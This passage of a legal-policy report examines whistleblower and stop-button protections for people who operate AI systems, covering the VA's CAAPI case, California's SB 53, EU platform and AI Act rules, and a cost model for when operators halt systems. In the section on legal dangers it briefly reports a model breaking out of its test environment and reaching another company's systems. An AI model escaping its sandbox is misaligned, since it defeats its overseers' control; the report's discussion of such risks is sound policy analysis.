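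The soldier's remedy is weaker than a civilian employee's, however. An inspector general investigates, and the secretary of the soldier's own service decides whether to correct the reprisal. The soldier can then ask a board that corrects military records for relief and take the matter to the Secretary of Defense, but the Act gives no right to sue the commander. The service also doesn't have to defend its action with clear and convincing evidence, as a civilian agency does. But retaliation is a crime under Article 132 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, so a service member who retaliates can face a court-martial. A civilian manager normally risks only discipline and a fine.

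### The fellow who tested a claims tool

A recent case at the Department of Veterans Affairs shows how an inaccurate model can amount to gross mismanagement. The whistleblower was a Presidential Innovation Fellow, a technologist hired by the US government for a short period, who joined the department in October 2020 to help shorten veterans' wait for disability benefits. Santiago (2026) reports in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* that the department was promoting an AI tool called CAAPI, which was supposed to take three to five days off each decision and save $1.5 million in labour costs.

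The fellow tested it and found that it made wrong predictions. In March 2021 he told his supervisor that the data did not support the promised gains. A larger analysis of 716,000 claims indicated that CAAPI was delaying claims by five days on average, and complicated ones by nine weeks. In April he published a blog post about the problems with the department's approval.

The department then repackaged the tool and put it back into production without changing the underlying classifier. In May the fellow went to the chief technology officer. In July the department withdrew CAAPI because the model probably did not reduce waiting times. The chief technology officer had recommended ending the fellow's engagement the day before. The department removed the fellow on 7 July 2021, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

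He appealed to the Board, which dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. To get a hearing there, an employee must allege facts that, if true, would show a protected disclosure and a resulting reprisal. On 22 September 2026, in case No. 25-1114, the Federal Circuit reversed the dismissal. It called his disclosures "detailed and facially well-supported" and found that he had sufficiently alleged gross mismanagement. The department handles more than 1.5 million claims a year, and the court found it plausible that running an unmodified tool on live claims was an error beyond reasonable debate.

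One judge wrote in a concurrence that the ruling should not discourage the department from experimenting with ways to clear its backlog, but that the department seemed not to have responded to reasonable attempts to raise concerns. The distinction is sensible because an agency that tries a tool, finds that it fails and withdraws it has not mismanaged anything, whereas this department allegedly resumed using the classifier after one of its own staff had measured the harm.

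The ruling settled only that the Board must hear the case. Courts assume at this stage that an employee's well-supported allegations are true, so no tribunal has yet found that the fellow's figures were correct or that the department punished him for reporting them. His evidence of a connection looks strong, because the official who recommended his removal had heard his complaint about two months earlier, and Congress lets employees use such timing to prove a connection. The department would then have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have removed him anyway. It may point out that it approved his blog post, which an employer trying to silence someone would not usually do. His rating will make it harder for the department to argue that it removed him because of his work.

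Agencies can win at that stage. MSPB's *Case Report November 18 2025* (2025) summarises *Frericks v. Department of the Navy*, in which a federal appeals court accepted that the Navy had proved it would have removed an employee even without the whistleblowing. More than five years after losing his post, the fellow still faces a hearing before a Board whose members the president can now dismiss.

His case is only partly useful to other operators. Few caseworkers can analyse 716,000 claims, and a clerk who sees forty bad decisions a month may not know whether they are typical. But the fellow could also show that the tool did the opposite of what the department had said it was for, and an ordinary operator could collect that kind of evidence. The checkpoint operators could do so if the company had promised fewer unnecessary searches and the guards' own records showed more of them.

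### Private employees and California's SB 53

An operator at a bank or a private hospital has no equivalent of section 2302. Private-sector employees in the United States rely on state laws and on many separate federal statutes, each covering a particular kind of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, and names New York as an exception.

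In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first state law to protect AI workers who report catastrophic risks. It applies to developers of the largest AI models, as defined by the amount of computation used to train them. These developers may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

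The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type the law lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to one patient at a time would not meet this definition, however many patients it eventually harmed.

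SB 53 also protects very few people, because its covered employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes contractors and freelancers, and a salesperson or data-centre technician who saw something alarming would probably not qualify either. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics of the bill had sought.

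SB 53 also leaves out nearly all operators. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model is not a frontier developer, so the law doesn't protect a nurse there who reports the model's errors. Even a frontier developer's employee who ran its threat classifier at a checkpoint would have to show that this work counted as managing the risk of a catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law could protect the nurse, but only if the nurse reasonably believes that someone has violated a law. Another statute covers hospital staff who report unsafe patient care.

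### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It covers reports of violations of federal law and of failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The danger does not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. The bill refers to the use of AI as well as its development, so it could protect the nurse as well as an engineer at an AI company.

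In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They add that the amendment would extend protection to contractors, who work for a company without being on its payroll. A bipartisan draft of a wider AI law, the Great American AI Act, also contains protections. As of August 2026 all of these were still proposals.

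The proposals would hold employees to a reasonable-belief standard and ban agreements that force future disputes into private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues regard them as a strong first step that does not address some of the pressures on people inside AI companies.

### Legal dangers and the case for covering them

Employees who notice a serious danger before lawmakers do have a strong reason to report it, but most private-sector laws give them little protection. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

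During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, a model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body, since running a risky test may not have violated any statute. The warning would have been most useful before anyone knew whether a crime or an accident would follow.

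Supporters can also point out that the proposed standard is old. Since 1978, American civil servants have been able to report substantial and specific dangers without waiting for a disaster. Britain has had a broader protection since 1999, covering employees who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered and think that reporting it is in the public interest. The danger doesn't have to be substantial or illegal.

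One of companies' two serious objections is that reports could expose trade secrets. Evidence that a model is dangerous may include its training methods, its weak points or the prompts that defeat its safeguards, which would help a competitor or an attacker. This is a good reason to restrict who may receive a report, and the bills do so by protecting reports made inside the company and to government bodies. It is a weaker reason to exclude such reports altogether, since officials already receive secret designs of aircraft and medicines.

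Since 2016, federal trade-secret law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't clearly protect an employee who reports a danger that violates no law, even though the official who receives the report may be just as trustworthy.

The other objection is that protection encourages unfounded reports. An employee who expects to lose their job might file one to make dismissal harder, and officials could waste months on it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised a similar objection about the armed forces in September 2025, when he told senior officers that he would overhaul the inspector general system and wanted "no more frivolous complaints". The problem seems especially likely in AI because experts disagree about how dangerous the technology is. If some respected researchers believe that advanced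 AI could kill everyone, it might be reasonable for any employee of any AI company to report the company's entire business as a danger.

The word "specific" prevents much of that. Under the test from the Chambers case, a researcher who warns that some future system might escape human control would probably fail, because nobody can show how likely that is or when it would happen. A researcher who reports that a particular model left its test environment last Tuesday has a much better case. A standard strict enough to satisfy employers would therefore exclude warnings about the long-term risks that worry many of the people it is meant for. It would suit operators better, since they usually report what a system has already done.

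Employers can still dismiss someone who reports a danger but performs badly, as long as they can prove that poor performance was the reason. Proof often decides these disputes. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case because almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but requiring the employer to produce its evidence would help a court find out.

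### The EU directive and the AI Act

European law protects more kinds of worker, but it mainly covers reports about breaches of law. The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 applies to private employees, civil servants, the self-employed, volunteers, trainees, former workers, and people who work under the supervision of contractors and subcontractors. A freelancer in the EU would therefore not have to prove they were really an employee first.

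Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Once they do, an inaccurate model will be easier to report in Europe than in the United States, because Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. A caseworker in a German benefits office could then report that a model for assessing claims was too inaccurate, without having to prove that managers had made an indefensible mistake. The Directive also treats technically lawful conduct as a breach if it defeats the purpose of a rule.

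The caseworker needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can report to their employer or go directly to a public authority, and generally should get a response within three months. They can go to the press if the authorities take no appropriate action in time, or if the caseworker has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. If the employer then demotes them, a court must presume the demotion was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

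The Directive addresses both objections that American companies raise. A worker may lawfully reveal a trade secret if doing so is necessary to expose a breach and the report meets the Directive's conditions, and no employment contract can waive that right. Countries must penalise people who knowingly report false information, but someone who makes an honest mistake is still protected.

None of this would help a soldier or contractor who reported the flags at the checkpoint, even if a European army ran it. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the report would not concern a breach of the Act.

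### Classified information and security clearances

The checkpoint software's error rate may well be secret, because an attacker could use it to estimate how likely a car bomb is to get through. If it is, a civil servant who gave it to a journalist would lose the protection of section 2302(b)(8), which excludes information that an executive order requires to be kept secret for national defence or foreign affairs. They might also face prosecution.

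The exclusion doesn't prevent them from reporting the flaw to an inspector general, the Special Counsel or an official the agency has designated. They can also give Congress classified information if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it doesn't reveal intelligence sources or methods. The soldier's communications with Congress or an inspector general must be lawful, which in practice means using a secure channel to reach someone with the right clearance. An operator with doubts can usually describe the problem in general terms first and ask the inspector general's office how to send the log.

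An agency can also retaliate by revoking a security clearance, which effectively ends the job of anyone who needs one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Board may not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. A separate statute prohibits agencies from revoking clearances as reprisal, but the employee must appeal through the executive branch. An operator on a classified system may therefore have the right to report a flaw but be unable to challenge a retaliatory revocation before the Board.

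### Non-disclosure agreements

Governments and companies also use contracts to keep information secret. Under US law, an agency's non-disclosure agreement must state that it doesn't override employees' rights to report wrongdoing, and the agency may not enforce one that stops them from reporting it to Congress, the Special Counsel or an inspector general. Federal purchasing rules bar contractors from using confidentiality agreements to stop their staff from reporting fraud, waste or abuse to the government's investigators.

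A nondisclosure agreement can still discourage people who don't know these rules. In September, Wagner (2026) reported in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that the Trump administration was considering drastically expanding agencies' use of the agreements. The bill, from Virginia Democrats, would let employees sue if an agency disciplined them for breaking one. For an employee deciding whether to email an inspector general, the threat of discipline may matter more than whether a court would eventually uphold the agreement.

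Private companies may be able to keep staff quiet with money alone. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An operator on an ordinary wage has less money at stake, but losing a final month's pay may hurt them more, and newspapers are unlikely to cover the case.

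### The November 2026 order on contractors

Contractor employees may report wrongdoing to members of Congress, but their employers now have to consult the White House before answering Congress's questions. This requirement comes from *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (The White House, 2026), an order President Trump signed on 20 November, weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both chambers. Contractors and subcontractors must tell the White House and the relevant agency about any current or future congressional request concerning their communications or work with the executive branch. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider covered by executive privilege, the doctrine that lets presidents keep some internal communications confidential (Higham, *Trump tightens grip on information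 shared with Congress*, 2026).

Agencies must consider ending the contracts of a company that doesn't comply or barring it from future ones, but neither penalty is automatic. The order's justification is that officials will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if they expect Congress to see it, and that government programmes will suffer. This has some merit, because executive privilege would be worth little if Congress could get the same document from the company that received it. But the order lets the administration decide what is privileged, and when the information concerns a failing system, the administration may be the customer that wanted it kept running.

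Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order was "clearly unconstitutional" (Will, 2026, *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*). In *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority*, Tillipman (2026) warns that companies must choose between risking their business's survival now and facing contempt proceedings later. Courts could decide the matter if the White House uses the order to block a subpoena.

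Tillipman notes that whistleblower law protects people from reprisal for disclosing misconduct to Congress, but does not protect a contractor from losing its contracts because it complied with a congressional request. The checkpoint company could lose its contract for fully answering a committee's letter that asked for every message about false flags.

The order seems not to cover an employee of the company who writes to a senator about the flags. Its reported terms apply to requests to contractors and subcontractors, and the employee is volunteering information on their own behalf. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so an employee dismissed for that letter could still bring a claim under the contractor reprisal laws. An employee writing such a letter would be wise to use a personal account and avoid speaking for the company.

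The order could still make the letter less effective. A senator who receives it will probably ask the company for records, and the company must then alert the White House and the agency. Officials could stop the company from handing over the most useful messages. They would also learn that Congress was asking about the gate, which could help them identify the letter's writer because only four people at the base have been watching the screen.

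Civil servants face a narrower restriction. Earlier in the same week, the White House told agencies to get its approval before their employees agree to testify to congressional committees. That directive governs testimony, and a much older statute bars interference with federal employees' right to give information to Congress. The civil servant at the desk can therefore still write to a member of Congress about the flags, though a committee may struggle to get them to testify.

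Freelancers may be worst off. A freelancer hired by a subcontractor is arguably a subcontractor too, so the order may require them to notify the White House when a congressional committee contacts them. But they may not count as an employee under the current reprisal statutes, which could leave them without protection for talking to Congress.

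## Halting a running system: authority, protection and liability

An inspector general may take months to act on a report about the false flags, whereas the switch at the checkpoint desk works immediately and all four operators can reach it. But a company can install a stop button at every desk and allow only the site manager to press it, or allow everyone to press it and then dismiss the first person who costs the company a day's revenue by doing so.

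Four sets of rules deal directly with human control over running AI systems. Two are EU laws, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as Uber that organise work through apps. The other two are a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons and a White House memorandum on AI in federal agencies. Only the Platform Work Directive protects the person who intervenes.

| | Means of stopping | Permission to use it | Protection afterwards |
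|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | a "stop" button or similar | the organisation using the system must give overseers "authority" | none in these articles |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | not specified | overseers can override automated decisions | from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | clear procedures for switching functions off | subject to the chain of command | none |
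| White House memorandum M-25-21 | a fail-safe, where practicable | left to the agency | none |

### The AI Act's stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that build high-risk systems, to design each system so that the person overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output. That person must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button, or a similar procedure, that halts it in a safe state. The Act requires these features only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that a particular system needs fewer of them.

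Permission to halt a system comes from Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't define authority, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A bank could therefore let its loan officers overrule a credit model on a single application but require a director's approval before anyone switches the model off for all customers.

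A deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to consider that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. These duties fall on the organisation, but an operator can help to trigger them. For example, if a loan officer has warned a bank in writing, the bank will find it hard to claim later that it had no reason for concern.

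Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a railway station against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it, so either of them can block action by declining to confirm, without stopping the system. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are probably the main uses of such systems.

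Neither article protects an overseer from the employer. Most EU countries require employers to justify a dismissal, so a loan officer there is safer than an American employed at will. But a bank could well argue that switching off a profitable model without approval was misconduct.

The duties also do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, the amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the rules for standalone high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The amendment appears not to have changed the wording of either article, judging by a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

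### Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, many of which use algorithms to assign tasks, set pay and dismiss workers. The EU's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) mostly covers these workers, but Article 10 also protects the staff who check the algorithms. In *New Kid in Town*, Dalkilic (2023) described the proposed rule on human oversight of platforms' automated decisions as a first at EU level.

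Staff who can reverse automated suspensions have many mistakes to correct. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems. Reinstating one wrongly suspended driver costs the company little, but an employee who does it forty times a week is showing managers that their system doesn't work, and may need protection from them.

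Under Article 10(2), platforms must have enough people to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects. These overseers must have the competence, training and authority for the job, including authority to override the system. They are also protected from "dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions. This protection covers demotions and punitive shift changes.

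Article 10 covers people whom a digital labour platform has put in charge of oversight. To count as a platform, a company must provide a service at a customer's request, at least partly online, organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and use automated systems to monitor those individuals or make decisions about them. A hospital with a diagnostic model or a ministry with a fraud model is not a platform, so Article 10 does not cover the people who oversee those models. It doesn't cover drivers and couriers because they aren't overseers, but other articles protect them when they exercise their own rights.

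Article 10 doesn't clearly require overseers to be employees. It refers to "persons", and the protection from dismissal or "its equivalent" suggests that a platform also may not end a freelancer's contract for overriding the algorithm. That would make it one of the few rules on AI oversight that protect operators whatever their employment status.

An overseer can override automated decisions, such as the suspension of a driver's account, but the platform decides whether to shut the system down. If overseers find that decisions have infringed someone's rights, or that there is a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may include changing the system or ceasing to use it. Restoring a single account is plainly part of an overseer's job, but an overseer who switches off the suspension algorithm for the whole of Milan may have gone beyond it and lost the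 protection.

Article 10(5) adds that only a human being may decide to suspend or end a worker's account, or take an equally harmful decision. The employee who makes that decision can keep the account open by not approving the suspension, without having to override the system. It is less clear whether an employee whose only role is approving suspensions counts as an overseer with protection from dismissal.

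The protection covers an override even if it turns out to be wrong. An overseer who reinstates a driver in good faith is still exercising the function, even if the driver had in fact been sharing the account. But a platform can probably remove an overseer who does the job badly. EU data protection law has a similar rule for data protection officers, who monitor how a company handles personal data. In *Leistritz* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that national law may give these officers extra protection, but may not force an employer to keep one who lacks the necessary professional qualities or fails to perform the tasks properly. A platform could use the same reasoning against an overseer who approves every appeal without reading it.

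Overseers may also struggle to prove why they lost their jobs. Under Article 23, once a driver or courier establishes facts that suggest the platform dismissed them for using their rights, the platform has to prove that it had another reason. The article is worded for people who perform platform work, so an overseer in the company's office must rely on the ordinary national rules of evidence. Breaches of Article 10 can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, the highest level in EU data protection law. However, data protection authorities enforce the article only on data protection matters, and a court might see the dismissal of an overseer as purely an employment matter.

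### Four states met the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a Hungarian report based on a survey by the news site EUobserver (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three countries, the same ones except Lithuania, and noted that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

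Some of the other countries may not take long to implement the directive. The main provisions of the Czech draft law were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026). In Germany, the upper house asked the federal government for a bill in September, according to *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (Eurofound, 2026). But late laws may also be weak. Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws, according to EUobserver's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

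The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and an employee generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. If a platform dismisses an overseer in Berlin for reinstating drivers, the overseer can ask the court to interpret existing German law in line with Article 10 as far as its wording allows. If the law can't be read that way, the overseer may have to sue the government for the delay. The EU's Court of Justice can also fine countries for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing the Whistleblower Directive late.

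Equinet's *Platform Work Directive*, a summary by the network of European equality bodies, points out that AI for managing workers also counts as high-risk under the AI Act. So from December 2027, people who oversee such systems at platforms should have a stop button, authority and protection from dismissal. Overseers at banks and hospitals should have only the stop button and authority. EU lawmakers could extend the protection to them by copying the sentence on dismissal from Article 10 of the directive into Article 26 of the AI Act.

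### American rules for weapons and agencies

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to weapons that can select and engage targets with varying degrees of human control. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, adds that operators must use these weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

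None of this lets an operator overrule a commander who wants the weapon left on, because the commander may be the one exercising the appropriate judgement. However, the directive comes from the top of the department, so a commander can't lawfully order a breach of it. A soldier ordered to keep using a weapon in clear breach of its safety rules therefore has an argument for switching it off, though a much weaker one if it rests only on the word "appropriate".

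The directive probably doesn't cover the checkpoint software, because the software flags vehicles but doesn't fire at them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government should treat software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, the directive might cover a classifier whose flags led guards to shoot.

The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the defence secretary to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth, worried that a hasty revision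 might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement. Congress may also require an update. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a House defence bill that would do so and a more detailed Senate version, but neither is certain to pass.

The White House's 2025 memorandum M-25-21 sets the rules for civilian agencies' use of high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test and oversee these systems, train the people who operate them and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Since April 2026, agencies have had to stop using systems that don't meet the requirements.

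Like the AI Act, the memorandum places the duty to stop a system on the organisation. It doesn't require agencies to let a caseworker suspend a fraud model, and it doesn't protect a caseworker who does. The civil servant's right to disobey doesn't cover a caseworker who switches off a model on their own initiative, because they haven't refused an order. The caseworker may therefore be better off waiting for a manager to order them to use the model illegally, and then refusing.

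### Captains, reactor operators and truck drivers

Some professions settled these questions long ago. US aviation rules make the captain of an aircraft directly responsible for its operation and give the captain final authority over it. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the captain may break the flight rules as far as the emergency demands, but must send the Federal Aviation Administration a written report if it asks for one. Because this authority comes from federal regulation, an airline can't remove it through company policy.

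Final authority does not by itself protect a captain's job. A separate federal statute protects employees who report safety violations, whether they work for an airline or one of its contractors. EU law is more explicit about mistakes. Regulation 376/2014 bars employers from penalising staff over safety incidents they report, even if the report reveals their own error. It makes exceptions for wilful misconduct and serious disregard of an obvious risk.

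The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has endorsed an industry standard that gives nuclear plant operators the authority and the responsibility to shut down the reactor when they judge that its safety is in jeopardy. They must also do so when a reading passes a set limit and the automatic shutdown fails. The Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers, including contractors' employees, who report violations. It also protects those who refuse to take part in a practice that nuclear safety law forbids, if they have told the employer why it is illegal.

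Contractors' workers at the US Department of Energy's own sites, which include nuclear weapons laboratories, have the clearest combination of authority and protection. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 851.20, gives them the right to stop work "without reprisal" when they discover that employees are exposed to imminent danger or another serious hazard, provided they act responsibly and follow the site's procedures. The rule is about workplace safety, so it would not help someone who stopped a model to protect the public. But it shows that the government can give a contractor's employees both the authority to stop work and job protection in one rule.

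The Surface Transportation Assistance Act protects truck drivers who refuse unsafe vehicles, but only if their fear is reasonable and they have first asked the employer to fix the problem without success. The Act also covers self-employed drivers while they are personally driving, so a label in a contract doesn't decide whether they can safely refuse, though it may for the freelancer at the checkpoint.

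A case under this Act shows how much can depend on exactly what the operator did. Alphonse Maddin was hauling a trailer through Illinois on a freezing night in January 2009 when its brakes locked. He reported the problem and waited for hours in a cab without working heat, until his body began to go numb. His employer, TransAm Trucking, told him to stay with the trailer or drag it with its brakes frozen. He unhitched it, drove away in the truck to get warm, and came back when the repairman arrived. The company fired him for abandoning the load.

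In *TransAm Trucking v. Administrative Review Board* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling in favour of Maddin, a truck driver, under the Surface Transportation Assistance Act. The majority reasoned that he had refused to operate the vehicle in the way his employer wanted. Judge Neil Gorsuch, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented because the Act protects drivers who refuse to operate a vehicle, and Maddin had driven his away. If a law protecting AI operators mentions only refusing, a similar argument could be made that it covers an operator who refuses to use a model but not one who shuts it down for everybody.

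### What carries over to AI

Employers and regulators could easily copy some features of an aircraft captain's role. Everyone on board knows who the captain is. A hospital could likewise name the person on each shift who may switch off a diagnostic model, and tell the doctors who it is. The captain's independence would be harder to copy because it depends partly on a state licence. AI operators generally have no such licence, and their employer can usually move them to other work.

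Automatic limits would help too. A reactor shuts itself down when certain readings pass a limit, so its operators don't have to justify every shutdown as their own judgement. An agency could program its fraud model to stop when, say, more than one in twenty of the cases that staff recheck turn out to be wrong. An operator would then have to use judgement only for problems the limit missed.

The comparison works less well for the consequences of stopping. A parked truck endangers almost nobody, and a reactor is usually much safer shut down than running with a fault. But if an operator switches off ambulance dispatch software, people still need ambulances, and the dispatchers may not have worked without the software for years. At the checkpoint, guards who go back to judging vehicles by eye may miss a real bomb. The AI Act requires that a system should halt "in a safe state", but some systems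 may not have one.

Faults in a model are also harder to detect than faults in a truck. A driver can feel the brakes failing, but a caseworker who sees three strange decisions in a morning can't tell whether the model is faulty or the cases were unusual. A rule that protects only operators with clear evidence of danger, as the trucking law more or less does, would fail to cover many sensible decisions to halt an AI system.

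### Liability for halting and for not halting

Depending on their status, an operator who halts a system against instructions can be convicted of disobedience, disciplined for insubordination or dismissed. Even without such instructions, a soldier could be charged with dereliction for halting a system if keeping it running was part of the job.

If an operator wrongly switches off the checkpoint software and a car bomb gets through, the victims may sue for damages. Under a 1988 federal statute, the Westfall Act, the United States replaces soldiers and federal employees as the defendant when someone sues them for negligence in the course of their work, so the soldier and the civil servant would not normally pay. The contractor's employee could in principle be liable, but the victims would usually sue the company, which has more money and is generally liable for its employees' negligence.

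The company might still try to recover its own losses from the employee. California law requires employers to cover most losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. German labour courts limit an employer's claim according to the employee's fault, so an employee owes nothing for a slight slip but may owe a great deal for gross negligence. A freelancer usually has no such protection. The subcontractor could sue for breach of contract over the hours of lost service, and the freelancer would need insurance or savings to cover the claim.

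The best-known prosecution of an operator concerns a failure to intervene. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, could have braked at any time, but investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

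Federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. But only the safety driver, who controlled the brake, got a criminal record. If a company gives its operators clear authority to stop a system, the public may be safer, but the operators may also be easier to blame when they don't stop it.

### When does it pay to press the button?

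A simple calculation shows how these risks affect an operator's choice. Suppose an operator sees signs of a fault and puts the probability that it is real at *p*. A needless halt costs the operator *C*1, in lost pay or a damaged reputation. Leaving a real fault running costs the operator *C*2 if somebody blames them for it, which happens with probability *q*. On average, halting costs the operator (1 − *p*) × *C*1, and leaving the system on costs *p* × *q* × *C*2. An operator who cares only about their own interests therefore halts when

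*p* > *C*1 / (*C*1 + *qC*2)

If *C*1 is 10, *C*2 is 50 and *q* is 0.2, the threshold is 10 / (10 + 10), or 50 per cent. Being blamed for a missed fault is five times as bad as halting needlessly, but blame is so unlikely that the operator lets the system run unless it is more likely than not to be faulty. Blame was almost certain for Vasquez, who was alone in a car with a camera inside, but it is much less certain when four people share a desk and a watch officer has told them all to keep the system running.

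Society bears the harm from a missed fault whether or not anyone gets the blame, so *q* does not affect when halting is best for society. If a needless halt causes 1 unit of harm to society and a missed fault causes 49, someone should halt the system when the probability of a fault exceeds 1 / (1 + 49), or 2 per cent. Between 2 and 50 per cent, the operator leaves the system running because that is best for the operator, although it is worse for everyone else.

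| Operator's situation | Halts when a fault is more likely than |
|---|---|
| The original figures | 50% |
| Certain blame for missing a fault (*q* = 1) | 17% |
| Cost of a needless halt falls from 10 to 2 | 17% |
| Cost of a needless halt falls to 0.2 | 2% |
| Cost of a needless halt falls to nothing | 0% |

Threatening operators with harsher punishment for missed faults is an inefficient way to close this gap. If the other figures stay the same, *C*2 would have to rise from 50 to 2,450 before the operator halted at 2 per cent. Immunity for halts in good faith lowers *C*1 instead. If the employer can't dismiss or sue an operator for an honest mistake, most of *C*1 disappears and the threshold falls quickly.

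The calculation also assumes that an operator who halts a faulty system faces no penalty, which may be too optimistic. An accident that didn't happen leaves no evidence, and managers may see only the lost hours. If they treat every halt as needless, the operator loses 10 whether or not the fault was real. With these figures, the operator has no reason to halt even when certain of a fault. Immunity would help here too, and so would a log that lets someone check afterwards whether the system was wrong.

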